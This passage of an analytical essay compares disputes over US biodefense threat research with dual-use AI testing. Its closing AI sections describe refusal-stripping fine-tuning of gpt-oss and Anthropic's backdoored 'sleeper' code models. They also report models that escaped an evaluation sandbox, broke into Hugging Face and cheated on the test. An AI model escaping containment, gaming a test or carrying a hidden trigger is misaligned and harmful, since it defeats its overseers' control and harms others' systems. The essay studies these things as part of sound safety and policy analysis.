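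Maureen McCarthy, director of research and development in Homeland Security's science division, defended the program more broadly in 2005. She said a defender had to understand how much material an attacker would need, how he would keep it stable, how he might deliver it and how well it would work. "You can't answer them in a vacuum," she said of these questions. Leitenberg replied that there was no vacuum, because Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention applied. A reporter summarized the department's position as saying that biodefense now required research that would not have been acceptable before the anthrax attacks of 2001. Leitenberg called this a barely qualified admission of the charge.

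McCarthy's questions are reasonable for a defender to ask. Clear Vision was meant to answer the same questions, and in 1989 Colonel Huxsoll had put most of them on the offensive side of his chart. The government already had some of the answers from hundreds of tests it ran with live agents and simulants in the 1950s and 1960s. But officials could learn little from those tests about engineered microbes, which worried them most.

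The fullest defense was *Biological threat characterization research* (2005), by James Petro and Seth Carus. They began with the weakness of intelligence. Policymakers should be able to learn from threat assessments which countermeasures to fund, they wrote, but the assessments were often unclear or late. Meanwhile, advances in biology and the possibility of crude terrorist attacks were adding to the threats to consider. A government with limited money therefore needed to check and rank these threats, ideally with laboratory data, and Petro and Carus thought Homeland Security's program would be a valuable addition.

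Petro and Carus acknowledged the treaty problem, and their position was close to the commentary's second claim. They wrote that a program of this kind would probably need "strict administrative guidelines and procedures" to keep it legal. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007), a briefing for members of Congress, also cites them for the point that foreign observers may distrust research even if it respects both the letter and the spirit of the BWC.

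### Experiments without a known enemy

The real disagreement was over whether poor intelligence was a reason to run experiments, as Petro and Carus thought, or a reason not to, as Leitenberg did. In his 2005 monograph for the Army War College, he objected to "threat assessment in the absence of a verified threat". His example was a published proposal to test whether certain viruses could cause mass infections if an attacker spread them in a way that does not occur naturally. The scientists who proposed it said that nobody could judge the danger without data. Leitenberg answered that innumerable projects of this kind were possible, and that each would break new ground that might be better left alone.

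Leitenberg thought the result would be an arms race in which the United States, at least at first, competed with itself. He took the idea from Jerome Wiesner, President John F. Kennedy's science adviser, who had watched some American engineers design nuclear warheads while others designed missile defenses. Each group responded to the other's work because it knew far more about that work than about Soviet projects, and assumed that the Soviets would make the same advances. In biodefense, a laboratory that makes a more dangerous microbe creates the need for a new countermeasure, even if no enemy has thought of the microbe.

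Something similar had happened during the Second World War. Okutani found in wartime archives that an American scientific committee concluded in 1942 that preparing a defense "necessitates a knowledge of the offense". With little intelligence about enemy programs, officials assumed that the enemy had already done whatever American and British scientists were doing. Germany did not have the programs they feared, and Japan was waging a different kind of biological warfare from the one they expected. The wartime effort produced only one successful vaccine, for a cattle disease, and its developers had started on it without first studying the disease as a weapon. By 1969 the United States had an arsenal of biological weapons but few usable medical defenses against them.

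This history is evidence against the belief that defense has to begin with offense, but it doesn't show that waiting for a verified threat is safe. American officials learned only between 1989 and 1992 that the Soviet Union had built the largest biological weapons program in history, violating a treaty it had ratified in 1975. If the United States had responded only to confirmed programs, it would have prepared for far too little during most of that time.

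By the account officials gave Okutani in 2007, NBACC's early work was more modest than the slides had suggested. The center had 35 to 50 projects a year. Most of the money went to traditional agents, and researchers had spent little time on enhanced or emerging ones. Its first national risk assessment, which Battelle carried out, ranked 28 human pathogens. Only one was an enhanced form, and there was evidence that such a strain already existed. The analysts ran their model twice, once with intelligence about what terrorists could do and once assuming that terrorists could get any of the agents. Gaps they found in scientific knowledge could become research projects.

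Leitenberg's objection applies to that last step, because a gap in knowledge is not evidence of an enemy. But the method clearly helped in at least one case, when the center found a weakness in the water supply and officials fixed it with a simple revision to existing standards, without publicizing the danger.

Leitenberg gave another example from ordinary medical research. The National Institutes of Health had funded work on countering a toxin, and the scientist planned to begin by collaborating on a more stable form that would be easier to study. The toxin's instability had frustrated both the American and the Soviet weapons programs. Nobody involved was hiding anything or had a military purpose, so the case illustrated the difficulty of separating defensive from offensive research, which had long concerned him, better than anything on Korch's slides.

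He also accused officials and publicists of helping to create the threat they described. For a decade, he wrote, they had exaggerated how easy a biological attack would be, and this was "almost certainly the single greatest factor" in drawing terrorists' interest. According to Leitenberg, statements by American officials in 1996 and 1997 had provoked al-Qaida's leaders into looking at biological weapons. If so, the exaggeration did harm, though al-Qaida apparently never obtained a pathogen. His claim is more convincing about al-Qaida than about terrorists in general, because the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, the other serious case in his monograph, began its efforts in 1990, before the decade he complained about.

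### The word "offensive" and the missing review

One of Leitenberg's legal complaints concerned Homeland Security's budget request for 2006, in which the department told Congress that the BWC prohibits developing and stockpiling "offensive biological weapons". The treaty does not limit its ban to offensive weapons. Leitenberg argued that adding the word "offensive" implied that a government could lawfully make defensive biological weapons, a category that does not exist in law.

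The wording had first appeared in September 2004, in a draft environmental study of the NBACC building. An arms-control group in Washington objected and pointed to a 1989 document in which the Defense Department had interpreted the treaty differently. Homeland Security kept its wording and replied that the document "has been superseded". Leitenberg believed that Homeland Security had chosen the word deliberately. He compared the episode to the Reagan administration's attempt in the 1980s to reinterpret the treaty limiting missile defenses, an attempt it gave up after the Senate objected.

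He may have read too much into the reply. The superseded document was an environmental review, and Homeland Security promised in the same passage of the budget request that NBACC would comply with the treaty. Still, the department repeated the word after critics had explained what was wrong with it, so the wording was probably not careless.

His complaint about oversight was stronger. In the monograph he wrote that nobody in the government reviewed all biodefense projects for compliance with the BWC, and that the Defense Department opposed creating such a review at the National Security Council. The Pentagon's own compliance groups had never looked at Project Bacchus, the small germ plant in Nevada. A new federal advisory board on risky biological research had no authority over secret projects.

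Homeland Security did set up its own review in August 2005. The Congressional Research Service reported two years later that a compliance office, separate from the research offices, and a group of senior officials examined every NBACC project before it began. If the group could not agree, the secretary of homeland security decided. This was an improvement on the handling of Clear Vision because the review came before the work. But the reviewers all worked for the department whose projects they were judging, and some of the senior officials also oversaw the research. Okutani mentions a newer review group, drawn from several agencies under a presidential directive, but lists it as a scientific review and notes that the document creating it was for official use only.

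### Tucker's remedies

Tucker, who shared most of Leitenberg's worries, proposed four changes in October 2004. They included having the United States declare every biodefense project to other BWC members and carry out threat assessments jointly with allies such as Canada, Britain and Germany. Joint assessments would give allied governments direct knowledge of the work, but would do less to reassure countries outside the alliance, which were the most likely to be suspicious. Cooperation with Russia had stalled because its military laboratories stayed closed to Western scientists.

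Tucker suggested an oversight board with members from several departments, including State, that would review even projects whose existence the government did not acknowledge. Congressional intelligence committees would receive detailed reports. He conceded that officials acting in bad faith could defeat any internal check, citing the Justice Department lawyers who had recently written that the president could disregard the laws against torture.

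Tucker thought that perhaps the most effective remedy was for the president to publicly give up making more dangerous microbes for threat assessment and urge other countries to do the same. Only the president could authorize an exception, to test existing drugs or vaccines against something another country had already made. Tucker believed little would be lost, because analysts tend to assume an enemy would solve a technical problem the way they would, and so usually prepare for the wrong weapon. He wanted the money spent instead on treatments that work against many diseases, and on the ability to develop a drug within weeks or months of finding a new microbe.

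Tucker's exception resembles Parker's, but it would have required the president to approve each decision. It also does not solve Petro and Carus's problem, because it assumes that the government will find out what another country has made.

Progress on these ideas has been slow. Homeland Security's internal review met part of the demand for oversight. On openness, Stiefel, Essix and colleagues were still compiling options for BWC members more than twenty years later, in *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (2025). They described the discussions as long stalled before a conference reopened them in 2022. The nearest thing to Tucker's restraint came in May 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes a microbe more harmful or more contagious, until officials had written a new policy. The order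 addressed the safety of biological research generally and was not the pledge to other BWC members that Tucker had in mind.

Construction of NBACC's building began in June 2006 and eventually cost $141 million. Battelle, the contractor on Clear Vision, won the contract to run the center. The Congressional Research Service reported that the government was making the whole building suitable for secret work and expected more than 95 percent of the staff to need top-secret clearances. Leitenberg had thought it almost certain that all of the threat assessment there would be secret. Officials told Okutani that the vast majority of the center's work was unclassified, though a project could become secret if it revealed a weakness. In 2017 the Trump administration proposed closing the center, but Congress kept funding it.

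### The anthrax letters

The political case for NBACC rested heavily on the anthrax letters mailed in the autumn of 2001. The government responded to the September 11 attacks and the letters with more money for biodefense and more laboratories, according to Gottron and Shea's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009). Civilian biodefense spending rose from $414 million in 2001 to roughly $7.5 billion in 2005.

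When Leitenberg and Tucker were writing, nobody knew who had sent the anthrax letters. Leitenberg insisted that until investigators found out, nobody could treat the attack as evidence of what foreign terrorists could do. If the anthrax had come from the American biodefense program, he wrote, the implications would "change entirely". Tucker thought the skill involved suggested someone with experience inside that program. He argued more generally that trusted employees posed the main risk of a leak, because background checks can miss a spy or a disturbed person and a pathogen culture is easy to carry out of a building.

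The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's medical biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. If the FBI was right, a biodefense scientist carried out the attack that justified much of the expansion of biodefense. That expansion gave many more people access to dangerous microbes. By June 2004 the government had already approved more than 11,000 people to work with them.

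The Ivins case supports Tucker's warning about insiders better than it supports the charge that NBACC was crossing a legal line. Ivins worked at the laboratory that Leitenberg had praised for avoiding secret research. A ban on enhancing microbes would not have prevented the attack either. The microbiologist Peter Gilligan pointed out to Goodman that the anthrax in the letters was a common strain that nobody had enhanced, yet it killed almost half of the people who developed the inhaled form of the disease.

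### The arms race that critics predicted

The commentary's fourth claim, that other states would copy the American program, is the easiest to compare with later events. In 2005 Leitenberg assumed that Russia was already running a smaller version. Tucker explained how this could become dangerous even if everyone meant well, through what political scientists call a security dilemma. Governments cannot see one another's intentions, so they respond to abilities. One country's defensive research looks threatening to a rival, which begins similar research, and the rival's program may gain momentum and eventually move into weapons work.

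Carus returned to the question in October 2025 with another specialist, Glenn Cross. In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, they judged such a race "highly unlikely". They counted about two dozen countries with organized weapons programs since 1900 and at most ten at once, in the late 1970s. By 2025 the American government named only Russia and North Korea as having offensive programs, though it had concerns about Iran and China. Even four would be a historically low number. Cross and Carus think the number is low mainly because biological weapons have little military use. They also found little evidence that past programs began in response to a rival's program, even where officials used reports about the rival to justify them.

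Twenty years without a visible race is substantial evidence against the strongest form of the prediction, but it is weaker evidence than the count suggests. Cross and Carus themselves say that intelligence agencies have often misjudged biological programs badly and can rarely detect small secret ones. They also counted weapons programs, whereas Leitenberg and his co-authors had predicted efforts like NBACC, which every government would call defensive and such a count would miss. A 2026 workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the dangers from state programs remained and that specialists had become more aware of how uncertain their knowledge was (CGSR 2026).

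Russia is the most important case, and it is difficult to interpret. For years its government had complained about American-funded biological research in former Soviet states. Arms Control Law's *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research* describes how these complaints grew more forceful before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and how Russia then used the BWC's complaint procedure to ask the United Nations Security Council for an investigation. The Council refused. The Congressional Research Service answered that the United States had been helping Ukraine with laboratory security and disease surveillance, and that budget requests, congressional hearings and the American embassy's website had all documented the work.

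Leitenberg wrote in 2020 about Russia's false accusations against American biological programs. He had acknowledged in 2005 that people who wanted to make such accusations could misuse his criticism of American biodefense, but he answered that officials rarely reconsidered anything unless critics raised it in public.

The Ukrainian affair complicates the argument that openness brings trust, because Russia made its charges against a program that the United States had described publicly for years. But openness probably helped with everyone else, since Cross and Carus report that the story was largely rejected outside Russia and its allies. They also found no sign that the story had led any country to start a weapons program.

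There is some evidence that Russia responded with new construction. The Pandora Report (2024) cites a *Washington Post* finding that, since 2022, Russia had been building what appeared to be new high-containment laboratories at Sergiev Posad, a former Soviet weapons program site. Gregory Koblentz, who directs a graduate program in biodefense, said he would not be surprised if an influential part of Russia's security establishment really believed Russia's own claims. If he is right, the construction is close to what Tucker feared, a government reacting to a threat that did not exist. But the State Department holds that Russia has an offensive program, and the site's history goes back long before NBACC. The new buildings could just as well belong to a program that would have grown regardless of what the Americans did at Fort Detrick.

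## The same question in AI testing and red-teaming, 2023 to 2026

AI developers now draw out or create dangerous abilities in models to study them, a practice similar to what Leitenberg worried about. Before releasing a model, a developer may run a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether the model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Some researchers go further and train a model to be more dangerous.

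People looking for a precedent in biology have mostly chosen gain-of-function research. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) compared proposals to restrain generative AI with the short moratorium that biologists observed in the 1970s, soon after learning to recombine DNA. In an online discussion titled *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, one participant suggested that AI researchers should first decide which functions are dangerous to develop. The result would be something like Colonel Huxsoll's 1989 chart of defensive and offensive work.

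Leitenberg does not seem to have figured in this debate, so the comparison rests on the structure of his argument. He asked whether a project creates a danger or measures one that already exists, and whether anyone has verified the threat. He also asked whether Americans would call the same work hostile if a rival did it, and who outside the program can see the work.

### What does not carry over

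The legal part of his argument has no counterpart in AI, because there is no agreed ban like Article I that a developer's research could violate. Someone who used an AI model to make a biological weapon would still break the laws against biological weapons.

Developers also build capable models to sell, whether or not anyone tests them. The CIA's replica bomblet existed only because the agency ordered it. A model that can help a vaccine researcher fix a failed experiment may be able to help an attacker do the same, and skipping the test would only leave the developer unaware of it. The case for testing is therefore stronger in AI than in biodefense, but only for abilities the developer was going to create anyway.

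A trained AI model is harder to contain than a microbe because it is a file that can be copied. The file holds numbers, called weights, and anyone who gets it and has suitable computers can run the model. Microbes multiply too, but a thief has to carry them out of a building and keep them alive. Some developers publish their models' weights and cannot take them back afterwards.

### Testing what a model can already do

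The mildest practice is to measure a model as it stands. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial the company ran before launching Beam. Novices had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus, with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. They did not know which model they were using. They had no laboratory, and nobody tested their plans.

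Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial was too weak to show this because it had few participants and one outlier, and the difference between the models was not statistically significant. Comparing two models also reveals little about how the participants would have done without either.

The exercise is still easy to defend by Leitenberg's standards. It added nothing to Beam's abilities, and few Americans would call a Chinese company hostile for checking its own product this way. The main hazard is the answers, because a good plan would be dangerous once written down, like the results of the Los Alamos smallpox simulation.

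Testing can also cause harm directly. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and reached the internet. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington research institute CSIS, the models broke into systems belonging to another AI company, Hugging Face, and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Biodefense laboratories have long had to plan for accidents of this kind, and the case for AI testing has to account for the same risk.

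### Training a model for the worst case

In August 2025 OpenAI was preparing to publish the weights of a model called gpt-oss. Developers usually checked such models by counting how often they refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, pointed out that this measured only the released version, which an attacker could retrain. They therefore retrained gpt-oss themselves, imitating a skilled group that had millions of dollars' worth of computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They made one version that no longer refused dangerous requests and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

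The biology version improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing requests and partly because it was more capable. It scored slightly better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one of the company's four biology tests and worse on the other three. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 overall. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity version hardly improved, and it failed every exercise in a simulated network unless given hints.

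OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below its "High" risk level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the work and agreed that gpt-oss was also below that level. The company published gpt-oss and withheld the dangerous versions.

This study is the closest AI counterpart to the projects that troubled Leitenberg, because the researchers created the thing they feared. The threat was partly verified. Other people had already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed, so OpenAI was copying a known practice, much as the Pentagon's Project Jefferson planned to copy a known Russian microbe. But Wallace and colleagues cited no attacker who had spent millions of dollars training a model for biological harm, so that half of the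 study assessed an unverified threat.

OpenAI's study would also look suspicious to outsiders. If American intelligence learned that a Chinese military laboratory was training a model to be as useful as possible for biological attacks, and keeping the result to itself, officials would probably not accept that the purpose was defensive. OpenAI's best answer is that it published the study, including its limits, and used it to make a decision about a real product. The CIA never did this with its bomblet. But a company that creates a dangerous file has to guard it, even if it never releases it.

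The study has a further weakness that resembles the arms race Leitenberg described. OpenAI gave weight to how much gpt-oss added to the open models already available, and found it added little. Each developer in a long series could truthfully say the same while the published models became steadily more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues recognized this and urged developers to consider the absolute risk as well. They also had not given rival models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and overestimated what gpt-oss added.

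### Building a model with a harmful trait

AI researchers have borrowed the term "model organism" from medical researchers, who give mice a disease to study it. In AI, a model organism is a model deliberately trained to have a harmful trait so that researchers can study the trait. For example, in an experiment Anthropic published in January 2024, researchers trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior.

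*Model Organisms of Misalignment*, an early proposal for this research at Anthropic, said there was hardly any strong empirical evidence for the most worrying risks, such as AI systems that trick the people training them, so it called for producing examples in the laboratory. Leitenberg objected to the same reasoning in biodefense.

Leitenberg's objection is weaker when applied to AI testing. A biodefense laboratory that engineers a microbe is guessing at what an enemy might make. An AI developer studying deception is studying a trait that its own products could acquire by accident, and it will go on building those products. A model with bad habits also poses little danger if its abilities are modest, whereas a microbe made more virulent is dangerous from the start. This second point weakens as researchers use more capable models, which they have reason to do because results from weak models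 may not apply to strong ones.

In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk by the researcher Evan Hubinger, model organisms also have a practical use as test cases for safety arguments about advanced systems. If a developer says its checks would catch a deceptive model, someone can try them on a model known to deceive. The comparison with testing a bulletproof vest therefore works better here than it did in biodefense. Nobody has banned deceptive models, although researchers often have to make the ones they use.

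### Whether AI makes up for a lack of skill

Building the Pentagon's germ plant in Nevada could not be a test of Leitenberg's doubts about terrorists' skill, because professionals did the work. AI researchers have since tested those doubts better by running an experiment with novices.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week experiment run in the summer of 2025. In an equipped laboratory, 153 people with little laboratory experience had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless substitute, known in biodefense as a simulant. Half the participants could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with some of their safety filters switched off.

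Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, 69 percent compared with 55 percent, and they tended to get further through the steps of each task. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from slightly less likely to more than twice as likely. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

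Written tests had suggested a much larger effect. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5 percent to more than 17. AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, perhaps because the researchers had given both groups the key scientific paper. Results from other studies vary widely. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 study of 100 participants that found at most a mild effect, and a later one in which people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did about 2.5 times as well.

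Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, that a lack of hands-on practice, which no text can supply, explained only part of the gap. They went back through the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the harder tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, but many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 ended up using both the right materials and the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. The 29 may have been the more able participants, so this figure could overstate how well novices in general would do. But the models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the same mistakes.

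Jia, Bostock and Mak argued in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* in October 2026 that people can learn basic laboratory skills within weeks or months, while expert judgment takes years. The 2025 trial supports both claims. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, but about one in fifteen finished the core tasks. If AI can increasingly supply the judgment, the remaining barrier is the basic skills, which people learn faster.

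Leitenberg's view of terrorists' limited skill therefore fits the laboratory evidence from mid-2025, but it is no longer a safe assumption given the models of late 2026. The trial also left out parts of what an attacker would have to do, such as obtaining materials without attracting attention and spreading the result. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* made some allowance for this, predicting that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would about double.

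### Two disclosures

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check for dangerous requests. Nabi's *Biodefense blind spot* describes an October 2025 report by Microsoft researchers that AI tools could design dangerous proteins that the software missed. The researchers worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. Before publishing, they warned the people responsible for the software and helped improve it, though the improved versions still missed some designs. They left the most sensitive data out of the paper and gave it to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva nonprofit that decides who may see it.

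The Microsoft researchers created new designs and knew of no attacker who was using the technique. Leitenberg might have objected on both counts. But designing a protein is far from making a weapon, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that a new genetic sequence is not dangerous merely because it is new. The researchers also found a weakness that others could repair, and they let an outside body control access to the details, an arrangement that none of the secret American projects had.

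The second case is larger and harder for outsiders to judge. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

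The companies stressed that the weaknesses lie in the mathematics and "have always existed". That puts the work on the measuring side of Leitenberg's first question, though a method for exploiting an old weakness is still new and dangerous knowledge. They justified the work by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Leitenberg distrusted this assumption in biodefense, but it is more plausible in cryptography, because researchers in every country can study the same published algorithms and other laboratories are also building capable models.

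The defenders also had an alternative, because newer American encryption standards without these weaknesses already existed. Both companies moved up their own switch to the first half of 2027. By contrast, a laboratory that invents a more dangerous microbe may have no vaccine to offer.

The announcement is similar in form to the limited declarations Tucker proposed for secret biodefense projects. It gives the public a reason to act, but it does not let outsiders check the companies' assurance that the danger is not immediate. It also leaves the US government with early knowledge of weaknesses that its own intelligence agencies could exploit.

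### Secret rules for testing

The government has been less open about its own role. In early August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before their release. Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that only participating companies would see the details, leaving American allies and other companies to guess what it contained. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text and sued on 1 September. In the group's account of the suit, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) agreed that the most advanced models need rigorous testing but objected that nobody outside the executive branch could see how officials decided which ones to approve.

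The administration reached an agreement with the group in September but then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that most of the 30 withheld records were messages to AI companies about which "trusted partners" could use a model early, and that one was the seven-page framework itself. Officials said that releasing such material could do "grave damage to national security".

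Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Test questions about weapons can help an attacker, and a company is entitled to keep its customer list private. It is harder to see why an entire seven-page framework has to be secret. Under Leitenberg's distinction between technical details and the purpose of the work, the White House could publish its rules and keep the tests secret.

Leitenberg would have liked the choice of testers even less. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, reports that the Treasury Department, the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) share responsibility for setting up the classified testing process. The NSA has a directorate for defending networks and probably knows more about the subject than the other two. But it also breaks into foreign communications to gather intelligence, so other governments have little reason to believe that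 it studies a model's abilities only for defense.
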